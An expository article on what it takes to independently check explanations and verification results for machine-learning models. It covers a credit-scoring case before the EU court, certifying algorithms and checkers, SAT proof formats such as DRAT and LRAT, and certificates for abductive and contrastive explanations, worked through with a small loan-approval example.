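# Certifying explanations and verification results in AI: what an independent check requires

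## What is checked when an explanation or a verification result is certified

To certify an explanation or a verification result is to supply evidence that lets a second party confirm it without trusting the program that produced it. Explanation programs report why a machine-learning model reached a decision, for instance which facts about a loan applicant settled the outcome. Verification programs report that a model can never behave in some specified way. Both kinds of program are complicated enough to contain bugs. Marques-Silva (2026) writes in *Trustable Explainable AI*, an overview of explanation methods built on formal logic, that the guarantees of these methods matter only if somebody can check the implemented programs for bugs.

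A case from Austria shows who might want such a check. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated her credit standing as insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the dispute, her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken EU data protection law by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the CJEU ruled in February 2025 that such information must enable the customer to understand which of her personal data the agency used, and how, and to challenge the decision.

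Suppose the agency now writes to her that two facts decided the refusal. She can confirm that both facts are true of her, but she can't tell from the letter whether they decided the refusal. The agency may have written in good faith and relied on a faulty program. The accuracy of such a letter is also a legal matter, since the headnote of the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) lists "verification of the accuracy of the information provided" among its subjects. It is hard to say what would let an outsider confirm the letter, partly because people who promise "certified" results promise quite different things.

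### Three meanings of "certified"

In everyday use, an authority certifies a product by deciding that it meets a standard. Aviation regulators do this, and they may also require separate evidence, called tool qualification, for the software tools that engineers use.

Researchers in programming languages use "certified" in a different sense. In *Certified Programming with Dependent Types*, a textbook on writing programs together with proofs about them, Chlipala warns at the outset that the title has nothing to do with government rules. He calls a program certified if it comes with a formal mathematical proof that it meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do. A plainer term is "verified program". The proof covers every input the program could receive, and a computer checks it once, before anyone uses the program. It guarantees only what the specification requires. In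 *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy describes CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine code and has a proof of this kind. He points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also count as verified, because it would never silently produce wrong code.

The remaining sense concerns a single answer. Some programs, known as certifying algorithms, produce a proof certificate with each answer. The certificate is a record of reasoning steps that a separate program, the checker, can use to confirm that the answer is right. Nobody has proved anything about the program that wrote the record. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes this as a "selfish" form of verification because it validates only the runs that happen.

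If the agency used a verified explainer, the refused customer has a general guarantee about all its explanations, but she must still trust that the agency ran that program. A proof certificate would concern her own refusal, and she could have someone she trusts check it. The two approaches can be combined. Chlipala and Leroy both observe that a program that emits proof certificates, joined to a verified checker that blocks every answer whose certificate fails, is as a whole a verified program.

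Papers use "certified" and "certificate" in different senses, and their titles often don't show which one is meant. In *Certified Computation* (Arkoudas, 2001), a certified result is one that comes with a formal proof of its correctness. In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Hurault and Marques-Silva apply the word to explanation algorithms that they proved correct in Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. In *Proofs as Explanations* (2025), a certificate for a decision tree's prediction is the path from the root to the leaf that the input reaches, so the explanation is itself the certificate. "Certified robustness", a common phrase in work on neural networks, refers to the property of a model that no input within a stated distance of a given one changes the prediction.

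### A loan classifier

Take a lender that asks three yes-or-no questions. Let x1 = 1 if the applicant has proof of income, x2 = 1 if she has a guarantor and x3 = 1 if she has savings, with 0 for "no" in each case. The lender grants the loan exactly when

x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3)

holds, that is, when there is proof of income and at least one of the other two. This rule is the model. The three facts are its features, and its output is the prediction, a word the field uses even where the model decides something and forecasts nothing. An applicant with all three, written (1,1,1), gets the loan.

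In Marques-Silva's general form, a model has features numbered 1 to m, each with a domain of possible values. The feature space is the set of all combinations of these values. A classifier is a function κ that assigns a class to every point in the feature space, and it must assign at least two different classes. The lender's feature space has eight points, and κ grants the loan at three of them: (1,1,1), (1,1,0) and (1,0,1).

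An explanation is a claim about this function. "Your proof of income and your guarantor were enough" means that κ grants the loan to everyone who has both, whatever their savings. Only (1,1,1) and (1,1,0) meet this condition, and the lender grants both, so the claim is true. This is called an abductive explanation, a set of features that is enough to guarantee the decision but would not be if any feature were dropped. "Your proof of income was enough" is false, because the lender refuses (1,0,0).

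A person can check eight points by hand, but fifty yes-or-no features give more than a thousand trillion points, so the check needs a program called a solver. A solver searches for values that satisfy every constraint in a given set. It reports SAT if a solution exists and UNSAT if none does. Strictly speaking, SAT solvers handle only true-or-false variables. Related solvers also handle arithmetic, which models with numerical inputs usually require.

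Before a solver can reason about a model, someone has to translate the model into constraints, and this translation is the encoding. For the lender it needs two extra variables, *a* for "guarantor or savings" and *y* for "loan granted":

a ↔ (x2 ∨ x3)

y ↔ (x1 ∧ a)

An encoding is faithful if, for every input, the constraints have a solution in which *y* agrees with the model's prediction and no solution in which it disagrees. Adding x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and *y* = 0 tests the claim about income and guarantor, because these constraints describe an applicant who has both and whom the lender refuses. The solver reports UNSAT because x2 = 1 forces a = 1, and a = 1 and x1 = 1 force *y* = 1, which contradicts *y* = 0. Such a demonstration that constraints have no solution is called a refutation. Removing the constraint x2 = 1 tests the claim that income alone is enough. The solver then reports SAT and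 returns the applicant (1,0,0), a witness against that claim.

The solver always searches for a counterexample to the explanation, and UNSAT means that none exists. Neural network verification works the same way. The constraints describe the network together with a violation of a safety property, and UNSAT means that no input produces the violation.

### Four questions about one answer

One property to check is whether the computation was done correctly. Commonly used SAT solvers are highly optimised C or C++ code that nobody has formally verified, so *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* identifies subtle bugs as a concern. A proof certificate addresses this concern by letting a checker go through the refutation step by step without knowing how the solver found it.

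But a valid refutation can support a false explanation. Suppose a programmer at the lender misplaces the connectives and encodes the model as y ↔ (x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3)). Then x1 = 1 forces y = 1, so the solver reports UNSAT when it checks the explanation "income alone was enough". The refutation has a single step, and any checker will accept it. The explanation is still false, because the lender refuses applicants like (1,0,0).

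One check is whether the claim is true of the model. It can be false because of a faulty encoding, or because the explainer never looks inside the model and works only from a collection of its past inputs and outputs. Three widely used tools, LIME, SHAP and Anchors, rely on such samples. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) defines sample-based explanations with the same formula as other explanations, except that "for every input" becomes "for every input in the sample". If the sample holds only the applicants (1,1,1), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), everyone in it with proof of income got the loan, so "income alone was enough" passes the test.

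Even an exact calculation over all inputs can still mislead readers who misunderstand what the result claims. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a small model with three features that outputs 1/2 whenever the first feature is 1, whatever the other two are. For the input (1,1,2), the first feature therefore determines the output by itself. The scores that SHAP is designed to compute, worked out here by hand and without approximation, are 0 for the first feature, −0.0625 for the second and −0.25 for the third. These scores are correct, but they measure how fixing each feature shifts the model's average output. A reader who takes them as an account of what determined this particular output will point to the second and third features, which had no part in it.

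Whether an explanation is true depends on the specification it is checked against, and experts can disagree about which one applies. PyXAI is a library that explains decision trees and collections of trees. Its developers, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, state in *PyXAI* that its explanations are sure to be faithful because the library uses the model itself. In 2025 four other researchers, including Marques-Silva, reported numerous errors in its output. The developers replied in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"* and conceded one bug, which they have since fixed. The library had mishandled ties in random forests, where many trees vote on the class, so some explanations were wrong. They argued that most of the other discrepancies came from judging PyXAI by a definition it does not use.

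The PyXAI developers' example has two features, an age A and a yes-or-no fact B, and a model that returns "positive" if A is above 5 and at most 30, or if A is above 5 and B is false. If an explanation is a set of features held at their actual values, the only minimal explanation for a person aged 25 for whom B is false is A = 25, since the age alone guarantees the result. PyXAI instead builds explanations from the conditions that occur inside the trees. Under that definition, "A is above 5 and B is false" is also minimal, because neither condition alone guarantees the result. The critics' test counts this explanation as an error because it mentions B needlessly. The developers are defending their own product, but anyone can confirm the example by hand, and it shows that a checker that uses the wrong definition can reject correct explanations.

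*Is the model the one in use?* Every earlier check could pass for a model that the lender retired last month. Ordinary software maintenance can also cause a mismatch. XReason is an explainer for models trained with XGBoost, a library for building tree-based models. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (2026), a study of a medical prediction model, reports that the public version of XReason depends on an older release of XGBoost, which may make the model behave quite differently. The researchers wrote a replacement that reads the trees directly from the release they were using. They did this for reliability, but the legal point is similar, because the CJEU asks for the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer. A refutation cannot establish what was applied, because it concerns only a set of constraints, not the software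 running on the agency's computers on the day of the decision.

A logically correct explanation may not help the person who receives it. The CJEU said that just sending someone an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, and suggested telling the person affected how far different personal data would have changed the result. Marques-Silva acknowledges that in some domains correct explanations are much longer than a human decision-maker can take in. Short explanations can also be unhelpful. In PyXAI's example, "a change of age could alter the result" is correct for a 25-year-old but almost useless to them, because turning 26 would alter nothing.

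Proof certificates are even harder to read. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) trained one neural network to translate verification certificates into English and another to reconstruct the certificates from the English. A symbolic program then checked the reconstructions. On 420 test certificates from financial compliance, their system scored 90.0% on this measure, compared with 76.1% for the best combination of general-purpose language models. This is evidence that the English usually preserves the certificate's content. Finding out whether compliance officers would understand it would require experiments with them.

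### What "independent" can mean

A lender might run a second explainer alongside its first and describe the result as independently checked. A check by a different program catches errors that only one of the two programs contains, but it misses mistakes in an encoding they share and gives an outsider nothing to examine.

An auditor who visits the lender and reruns the original explainer works for a different organisation and has no stake in a favourable result. But the rerun will reproduce every bug in the explainer, along with any wrong answer those bugs caused.

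Proof certificates allow a check without access to the producer's code. In Leroy's description of this arrangement for compilers, the recipient of compiled code also receives a proof about it, runs a checker locally, and has to trust only that checker. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* adds that this scales because the form of a certificate depends only on the specification, so one checker can serve every program claimed to meet that specification, including programs not yet written. The agency could keep its explainer secret or change it often without affecting the check.

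To confirm that income and a guarantor were enough, a checker needs the rule x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3), or an encoding that someone has compared with it, but a credit agency may regard its rule as a trade secret. The CJEU has ruled that the agency must then give the protected information to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much of it the customer may see. This brings in a different organisation but does not give it a checker. An authority that has the model but can only rerun the agency's own explainer is in the same position as the auditor.

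## Witnesses, proof certificates and checkers

An authority that holds the credit agency's model can do better than rerun the agency's explainer if the explainer supplies evidence to check along with each answer. Computer scientists worked out what that evidence has to be while studying problems much older than machine learning. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) count more than a hundred algorithms that supply it, including some for textbook tasks such as finding shortest paths.

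### Certifying algorithms

An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y. A certifying algorithm also returns an object w, and a checker reads x, y and w and accepts or rejects. Write φ(x) for "x is the kind of input the program expects", ψ(x, y) for "y is a correct output for x" and W(x, y, w) for "w passes the check". McConnell and colleagues require that

W(x, y, w) ⟹ ¬φ(x) ∨ ψ(x, y)

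holds for every x, y and w. If the checker accepts, then either the input was of the wrong kind or the output is correct. The program that produced y and w does not appear in the formula, so the guarantee holds however badly somebody wrote that program, and even if somebody tampered with it.

Their introductory example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The problem is to decide whether the points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. For example, the points could be five people, A to E, who have to split into two teams, with a line between any two who refuse to work together: A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–A. A conventional program outputs "no", and the user has to trust the answer.

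A certifying algorithm starts by colouring A red. It then repeatedly takes a coloured point, gives its uncoloured neighbours the other colour, and records where each colour came from. B and E turn green, then C turns red because of B, and D turns red because of E. The line C–D now joins two red points. The recorded trails from C and D both lead back to A, and together with C–D they form a loop of five lines. Colours have to alternate around a loop, which is impossible if the number of lines is odd, so the loop proves that no two-colouring exists. If no line had joined two points of the same colour, the algorithm would have returned the colouring.

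A user can check either output, a two-colouring or an odd loop, in a minute. To check an odd loop, she only needs to confirm that it is in her graph and that its length is odd. She doesn't need to know the theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains such a loop.

### What makes a certificate useful

McConnell and colleagues require that the check be easy and that it also be easy to prove that passing it makes the answer correct. They admit that "easy" is partly a matter of taste, but two bad designs show why they need both conditions. In the first, a program supplies a complete record of its execution. Anyone can replay the record, but the replay shows only that the program took the recorded steps, and the user would still have to prove the program correct before concluding anything about the answer. An audit trail from the credit agency's explainer would have this defect. In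 the second, the checker ignores w and works out from scratch whether y is correct. It would be easy to see that its approval means y is correct, but the checker would have to solve the original problem.

*Proofs, Proof Logging, Trust, and Certification* (Nordström, 2021) illustrates the same balance with three possible proofs that 25957 is the product of two primes. "Factor it and see" leaves all the work to the listener. A table of remainders from dividing 25957 by one smaller number after another is acceptable but excessive. With "101 × 257", the listener only has to do one multiplication and two quick tests that the factors are prime.

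The checker should also be much simpler than the program it checks. In LEDA, a software library that Mehlhorn and Näher began building in 1989, the program that pairs up as many points of a graph as possible has 280 lines of code, and its checker has 26. The planarity test, which decides whether a graph can be drawn on paper without lines crossing, has 900 lines, and its checkers total 130. Code that short is easier to get right, and programmers can write it in a language that supports formal proof even if the main program is in C++. Researchers have since proved a LEDA checker correct in this way.

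The planarity test is also the reason LEDA has checkers. The library added the test in 1991, basing it on a well-known and correct algorithm. Two years later a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program had classified as impossible to draw without crossings, along with a drawing that had none. It took them days to find the bug. The program had always supplied a drawing with a "yes", but it gave no evidence for a "no".

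Even a good checker can detect only errors that show up in the data it examines. A checker for a sorting program has to confirm that the output is in order and compare it with the original input, because an ordered list can still be missing half its entries. For that comparison, it needs a copy of the input that the sorting program could not alter. Likewise, whoever checks the refused customer's explanation should get her data and the model from somewhere other than the explainer's output.

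The "wrong kind of input" clause in the formula also matters, as binary search shows. Binary search looks up a number in a sorted list and can justify "not in the list" by pointing to two neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger. If the list isn't sorted, the number may be elsewhere, but a checker that looks only at those two entries will still accept the answer.

### Why absence is harder to prove than existence

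Checking the witness (1,0,0) against the claim "income alone was enough" takes one run of the lender's model, and would still take one run if the lender asked five thousand questions. The model's decision on a single applicant cannot prove that income and a guarantor are enough, because that claim means that no applicant with both would be refused.

In complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, a yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short witness that a program can check quickly, and to coNP if every "no" has one. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the witness's length and the checking time grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. Exponential growth, such as doubling with every additional variable, is too fast. The question of whether a set of constraints has a solution is in NP, because the solution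 is the witness.

The two-colouring question belongs to both NP and coNP. A graph with no two-colouring always contains a loop of odd length, so the algorithm can prove that no colouring exists by producing that loop. Nobody knows of a comparable object for constraints in general. If every set of constraints without a solution had a short, quickly checkable certificate, NP and coNP would be equal. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are, but no one has proved it either way. For now, the certificate for UNSAT is a record of reasoning, and its length may grow exponentially in the worst case.

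McConnell and colleagues chose not to define certificates as short, though others had suggested it, because only questions in both NP and coNP could then have certifying algorithms, and certificates had already proved useful for harder problems. One of their examples is a round trip through 85,900 cities. A heuristic found the trip, and other researchers then certified that no shorter one exists by dividing all possible trips into cases and proving a minimum length for each. Nordström's definition of a proof system also allows long proofs. The checker's running time must be polynomial in the combined length of the claim and the proof, but the proof may be far longer than the claim.

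The method may still be practical despite an exponential worst case. Nordström notes that solvers often work surprisingly well on problems that are intractable in theory. A solver's running time also limits the length of the proof it can write.

### How SAT solvers log their proofs

SAT solvers read constraints as clauses, which are statements joined by "or". As Nordström describes it, a solver guesses a value for some variable and then works out which other values that guess forces, a process called unit propagation. If all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. The solver continues until it finds a solution or two clauses force opposite values for the same variable. After such a conflict, it identifies the combination of values responsible and adds a new clause that rules it out. These learned clauses, written down in order, are most of what a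 proof needs.

Take four clauses about three true-or-false statements a, b and c:

1. a ∨ b
2. a ∨ ¬b
3. ¬a ∨ c
4. ¬a ∨ ¬c

Suppose the log's first line is the clause "a". To check it, the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true and clause 2 forces b to be false, which is a contradiction. So a must be true, and the checker adds it to the list as clause 5. The next line of the log is the empty clause, which is false because it has no alternatives. To check it, the checker propagates from the clauses it already has. Clause 5 makes a true, so clause 3 forces c to be true and clause 4 forces c to be false. This contradiction doesn't depend on any assumption, so the four original clauses have no solution.

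This log has two lines, "a" and the empty clause. It doesn't show how the solver derived "a", and the checker doesn't need that information. For the lender's claim about income and a guarantor, the whole log is the empty clause, because propagation alone refutes those constraints.

*Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues, 2025) describes DRAT as the dominant proof format for SAT solvers. DRAT adds two features to the scheme above. One is deletion. Once "a" is on the list, clauses 1 and 2 are redundant, and the log can include an instruction to discard them. Real logs can contain millions of clauses, and keeping them all slows propagation.

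DRAT also permits clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them leaves at least one solution if there was one before. Solvers use this to introduce abbreviations, such as a new variable d that stands for "a and b". The original clauses imply nothing about d, but any solution to them remains a solution once d gets the matching value. To test a new clause C, the checker picks one alternative p in C and looks at every existing clause D that contains ¬p. For each such D, it assumes that everything in C and everything in D apart from ¬p is false, and propagation must then lead to a contradiction. If no existing clause contains ¬p, C passes without further checks.

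A DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that produce each contradiction, which can take as long as the solving did. The related format LRAT lists these clauses as hints. The line for "a" would also list clauses 1 and 2, and the line for the empty clause would list 5, 3 and 4, in the order in which the checker needs them. The checker then only looks up the listed clauses, which makes it simple enough that formally verifying it is realistic. Commonly, a fast, unverified program adds the hints to a DRAT log, and a verified LRAT checker then checks the result. If the fast program makes a mistake, the verified checker may reject a good proof but will not accept a bad one.

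### Proofs with inequalities

Some simple facts have no short resolution proof. For example, counting shows that n + 1 people cannot each have their own room if there are only n rooms. Each step of a resolution proof merges two clauses that disagree on one variable, as (a ∨ b) and (a ∨ ¬b) merge into a. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the room example grow exponentially with n. A DRAT log can avoid this growth by introducing new variables, but only if the solver finds useful ones.

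Pseudo-Boolean proofs replace clauses with inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. Suppose n + 1 people must be placed in n rooms, with at most one person per room. Each person needs at least one room, so adding the inequalities for all the people gives at least n + 1 assignments. Each room takes at most one person, so adding the inequalities for all the rooms gives at most n. Combining the two totals gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 1, which completes the proof after about 2n additions.

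VeriPB is a checker for proofs of this kind. Its basic rules allow inequalities to be added, multiplied by positive whole numbers, and divided with rounding up. A clause is a special case of an inequality. Clause 1 above becomes a + b ≥ 1 and clause 2 becomes a + (1 − b) ≥ 1. Their sum is 2a + 1 ≥ 2, or 2a ≥ 1, and dividing by 2 and rounding up gives a ≥ 1, which is the clause "a" again. Clauses 3 and 4 give 1 − a ≥ 1 in the same way, and adding the two results gives 1 ≥ 2.

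In 2021 Nordström called proof logging a success story for SAT but said that it remained out of reach for more expressive solvers, and even for some advanced SAT techniques. By late 2025 Bleukx and colleagues could list proof-logging work on pseudo-Boolean optimisation, MaxSAT and constraint programming. MaxSAT solvers satisfy as many constraints as possible, while constraint programming uses whole-number variables and allows constraints such as "these are all different". This wider coverage matters for machine learning because few models reduce neatly to clauses. Neural networks with numerical inputs need certificates that can handle real arithmetic, and researchers have built separate formats for them.

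### Three routes to trust

Solvers sometimes give wrong answers. McConnell and colleagues report that version 4.2 of Mathematica, a widely used mathematics package, returned 2 when asked for the smallest x that equals both 1 and 2, although no such x exists. When asked for the largest such x, it reported that the problem was unbounded. They also cite failures by CPLEX and SoPlex, two popular optimisation programs that round numbers as they calculate. Nordström says that even the best commercial solvers are sometimes wrong and that users have no sure way of telling when.

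The easiest response is to test the solver on problems with known answers and fix what fails. This catches many bugs, but a solver has far more possible behaviours than anyone can try, and a hard problem can't serve as an ordinary test if nobody knows its answer. LEDA's developers tested the library extensively, but at least two of its major programs were still wrong at release.

Developers can also prove the solver correct once, but the work is enormous. In 2021 Nordström judged that verification methods could not cope with the complexity of modern solvers, although he called recent work on SAT solvers exciting. Strictly speaking, the compiler, operating system and processor also need verifying, which a proof of the solver alone doesn't do. Whenever developers change the program to make it faster, they have to repair the proof.

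Checking every answer moves work from the developer to each run, and the added running time depends on the problem. For pairing up points in a graph, the check takes a negligible share of the total time. Certifying the planarity test multiplies its running time by two to ten. For one related graph problem, McConnell and colleagues knew of no certifying algorithm as fast as the best ordinary one. Nordström points out that the check catches errors from any source, including compiler bugs, hardware failures and cosmic rays. However, passing the check guarantees nothing about the next answer. If the check fails, the user is left without an answer to rely on and can't conclude that the answer was wrong, since the fault may lie in the certificate.

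McConnell and colleagues prove that certifying answers is never fundamentally harder than verifying the program. If a program has been proved correct, a certificate for any of its answers can consist of the program's text, the proof and a record of the run. They concede that nobody would build certificates this way, because people use certificates when proving the program correct is impractical.

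In practice developers combine the routes. With a checker they can test on any input, because they don't need to know the right answer in advance. To write a checker, they must also state exactly what counts as a correct answer. When Mehlhorn and Näher wrote checkers for LEDA, they discovered that one of their programs relied on the unstated assumption that every point in the graph had at least one line attached. None of the three routes helps if the constraints misdescribe the model, as in the lender's encoding with the misplaced connectives.

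### Turning proofs into readable steps

A proof log may pass a checker and still be useless to the person whose case it concerns, because she can't read a million clauses about variables that a solver invented. McConnell and colleagues would reply that she only has to understand why a valid certificate settles the matter, and the rule "assume the opposite and derive a contradiction" is not hard to grasp. Understanding this gives her a good reason to accept the answer, but she still won't know why it is true.

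Bleukx and colleagues try to recover the reasons for a solver's result from its proof log. They work with constraint programming, where a user states rules such as "the numbers in this row are all different" and the solver may report that no solution exists. A step-wise explanation leads from the rules to the contradiction in small steps, each using a few rules and earlier results to establish a simple fact, such as "this cell must be 4". Earlier methods searched for every step separately, which required solving many hard problems in a row. Bleukx and colleagues instead have the solver write one proof and then rewrite that proof as a step-wise explanation.

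The rewriting works by deleting unwanted steps and giving each one's reasons to every later step that relied on it. The program first removes all steps about variables that the software introduced while translating the user's rules, and replaces the solver's low-level constraints with the rules they came from. It then works backwards from the contradiction and discards whatever played no part in it. Finally, it removes intermediate results that involve several variables, since people find these hard to follow, and merges steps that have the same reasons. An optional stage looks for a smaller set of reasons for each remaining step.

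The tests used 100 unsolvable Sudokus, 100 factory schedules with impossible deadlines and 102 small models containing a deliberate mistake. The earlier method ran out of time or memory on 29 of the 102 models. The simplest version of the new method was about 100 times faster than the earlier one on the Sudokus and schedules, and the slowest version was at least ten times faster on all three sets.

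On the Sudokus, the best version was faster but needed more steps than the earlier method, an average of 62.6 compared with 37.2. Its hardest step also combined more rules, an average of 3.4 compared with 1.2. A few Sudokus account for most of that second difference, since in more than half of them no step needed more than one rule. On the schedules, the two methods needed almost the same number of steps, 2.2 and 2.1. These figures measure the number and size of the steps, and no readers took part in the evaluation. Still, a person can check a one-rule step by hand. Because the rules are the user's own, such a check would also expose an error in translating them for the solver. But Sudokus and schedules have rules that people wrote and understand, while the constraints that describe a neural network are mostly arithmetic on its learned weights, and quoting them one at a time would not help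 a reader.

Another option is to translate the certificate into English, but the translation may be wrong. The reconstruction test, on which the system of Rodriguez and colleagues scored 90.0%, checks for errors by rebuilding the certificate from the English text. Their certificates come from model checking, which examines the sequences of states that a process can go through, such as the stages of a customer identity check. A typical certificate lists either a path to some state or a set of states that the process never leaves. A text passes if the rebuilt certificate contains no fact that is not in the original, so a text that omits facts can still pass.

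Much of the system's 90.0% pass rate comes from repeated attempts. With its best single setting, it passed only 61.7% of the time, less often than the best pair of general-purpose language models. For the harder kinds of certificate, it therefore produces texts under 37 settings and keeps the one from which the second network recovers the most. Rodriguez and colleagues did not run a similar search with language models, which would be far slower and more expensive, so the comparison partly reflects how many attempts each side had. The system passed 82.4% of the time on sentence patterns it had not seen in training.

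The researchers regard 90.0% as a lower bound on the share of faithful texts, because the second network also fails 3.6% of reference texts known to be correct. That holds only if the second network rarely passes bad texts, and choosing among 37 candidates by its own reconstructions could favour texts that it should fail but passes. Shuffling the words of each text reduced the pass rate from 61.7% to 6.2%, which is some evidence against this because it shows that the network depends on what the sentences say. The researchers still accept that they cannot rule out subtler adaptation between the two networks.

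The system also has a small vocabulary of 543 words and symbols, and its accuracy falls on certificates with more than about 15 states spread over three or more sequences, whereas a solver's log can run to millions of lines. The only evidence from readers is informal feedback from the staff responsible for the compliance processes, who found the texts understandable. A compliance officer who relies on such a text is trusting a trained network to have translated the certificate correctly, so the original should stay on file for a checker to verify.

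## What a certificate for an explanation must contain

An abductive explanation such as "your proof of income and your guarantor were enough" is correct only if the two facts together guarantee the loan and neither does alone. A solver's refutation proves only the first condition, so a checker needs more than a proof log.

### Definitions

Let v be the applicant whose decision needs explaining and κ(v) the decision she got. Marques-Silva defines a weak abductive explanation as a set X of features such that

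for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

A set of features X is sufficient if everyone who shares the applicant's values on X gets the same decision. This definition is "weak" because it allows unnecessary features. For example, the set of all features is always sufficient, since only the applicant v has all of v's values. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set.

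A weak contrastive explanation is a set Y of features such that

there is an x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

Here changing only features in Y can change the decision. A contrastive explanation is again a set with no padding.

The applicant (1,1,1), who has proof of income, a guarantor and savings, qualifies for a loan under the lender's rule x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3). This decision has two abductive explanations, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, and two contrastive explanations, {x1} and {x2, x3}. She would not qualify if she lost her proof of income, or if she lost both her guarantor and her savings, but she would still qualify if she lost only one of those two.

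Explanations commonly include unnecessary features, even when they come from models that people consider easy to read. Suppose the lender writes its rule as a decision tree that checks savings first, then a guarantor, then income. An applicant with a guarantor and income but no savings follows a path that includes all three features, although the guarantor and income alone guarantee the loan. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, warns that explanations read off such "interpretable" models can be arbitrarily redundant. The path is a valid certificate that its features are sufficient, but it doesn't show whether all of them are needed.

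### The certificate for income and a guarantor

To prove that {x1, x2} has no padding, it is enough to test the sets that leave out just one of its features. For a set of 20 features, that means 20 tests instead of more than a million. Adding features to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, because fewer applicants share all the listed values. So if removing one feature makes a set insufficient, removing more cannot make it sufficient again. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, use this property, called monotonicity, to write the definition of an abductive explanation as a single "for every" claim followed by one "there is" claim for each feature.

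The complete certificate for {x1, x2} therefore has three parts:

- a refutation of the constraints x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and "loan refused"
- the applicant (0,1,1), who has a guarantor and whom the lender refuses, so x1 cannot be dropped
- the applicant (1,0,0), who has proof of income and whom the lender refuses, so x2 cannot be dropped

For each of the two applicants in the refutation, the checker confirms that she shares v's value on the remaining feature and then runs the model on her.

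Running the model on the witnesses can also expose padding caused by a faulty encoding, because the run doesn't use the encoding. Suppose a programmer had encoded the rule too strictly, as y ↔ (x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3). The explainer would report that all three facts were needed and offer (1,1,0) as the witness that savings cannot be dropped. The real model grants that applicant the loan, so the checker rejects the certificate. An encoding that is too generous is more dangerous, because it can make the explanation too short, and witnesses can't expose that. With the misplaced connectives described earlier, the witness that income cannot be dropped from "income alone was enough" may be (0,0,0). The real lender also refuses that applicant, so nothing in that certificate fails.

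A certificate for a contrastive explanation has the opposite structure, with one witness for the main claim and one refutation for each feature. For {x2, x3}, the witness is (1,0,0). One refutation shows that an applicant who keeps her income and savings gets the loan with or without a guarantor, and the other shows that an applicant who keeps her income and guarantor gets it with or without savings. The witness is enough for a customer who only wants to know that changing some facts could alter the result. It is also more informative than the explanation, which only names the features, because it gives values that change the decision.

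The refutations can use solvers' existing proof formats, because finding an explanation can be posed as a constraint problem. A solver can treat the encoding and "loan refused" as fixed constraints and the applicant's own values as optional ones. An abductive explanation is then a minimal set of optional constraints that makes the whole problem unsolvable, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal makes it solvable again. Marques-Silva points out that explainers can reuse established algorithms for finding both.

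### Proving that no shorter explanation exists

An explanation from which nothing can be dropped may still be longer than another one. Under the mistaken rule x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3), an applicant with all three facts has the abductive explanation {x2, x3}. Neither fact can be dropped from it, but {x1} is a shorter explanation.

Under the lender's actual rule, the witnesses already in the certificate prove that no single feature is enough. The refused applicant (0,1,1) differs from v = (1,1,1) only in x1. Any sufficient set must contain x1, because otherwise this applicant would match v on the whole set and should have got the loan. The refused applicant (1,0,0) differs from v in x2 and x3, so any sufficient set must also contain at least one of those. No single feature meets both requirements, so every sufficient set has at least two members.

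This argument works for any model. Let X be a sufficient set and Y a weak contrastive explanation. If they had no feature in common, the witness for Y would match v on X and still get a different decision, which contradicts the sufficiency of X. Conversely, if X is not sufficient, some input matches v on X and gets a different decision. The features on which it differs from v form a weak contrastive explanation that shares no feature with X. So a set is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation.

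A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element from each of them. The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. For the lender, a set that hits both {x1} and {x2, x3} must contain x1 and either x2 or x3, so the minimal hitting sets are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Marques-Silva traces this duality to Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. Explainers use it to list explanations, since each new explanation of one kind narrows the search for the other kind.

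The lower bound was easy to find in the loan example because {x1} and {x2, x3} don't overlap. It can be harder to find when sets do overlap. Suppose another lender grants a loan to anyone who has at least two of the three facts. For an applicant with all three, the contrastive explanations are {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. Any two of them overlap, so counting non-overlapping sets proves only that an explanation needs at least one feature. To prove that it needs at least two, the checker must also verify that no single feature belongs to all three sets. With hundreds of overlapping sets, finding the smallest hitting set is a hard problem, and the certificate then needs a further refutation to show that no set of, say, four features includes a member of every set.

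### Claims that need more evidence

A customer may care less about an explanation than about whether her postcode could have had anything to do with the refusal. Researchers call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant if it appears in none. By the duality, the relevant features are also those that appear in at least one contrastive explanation.

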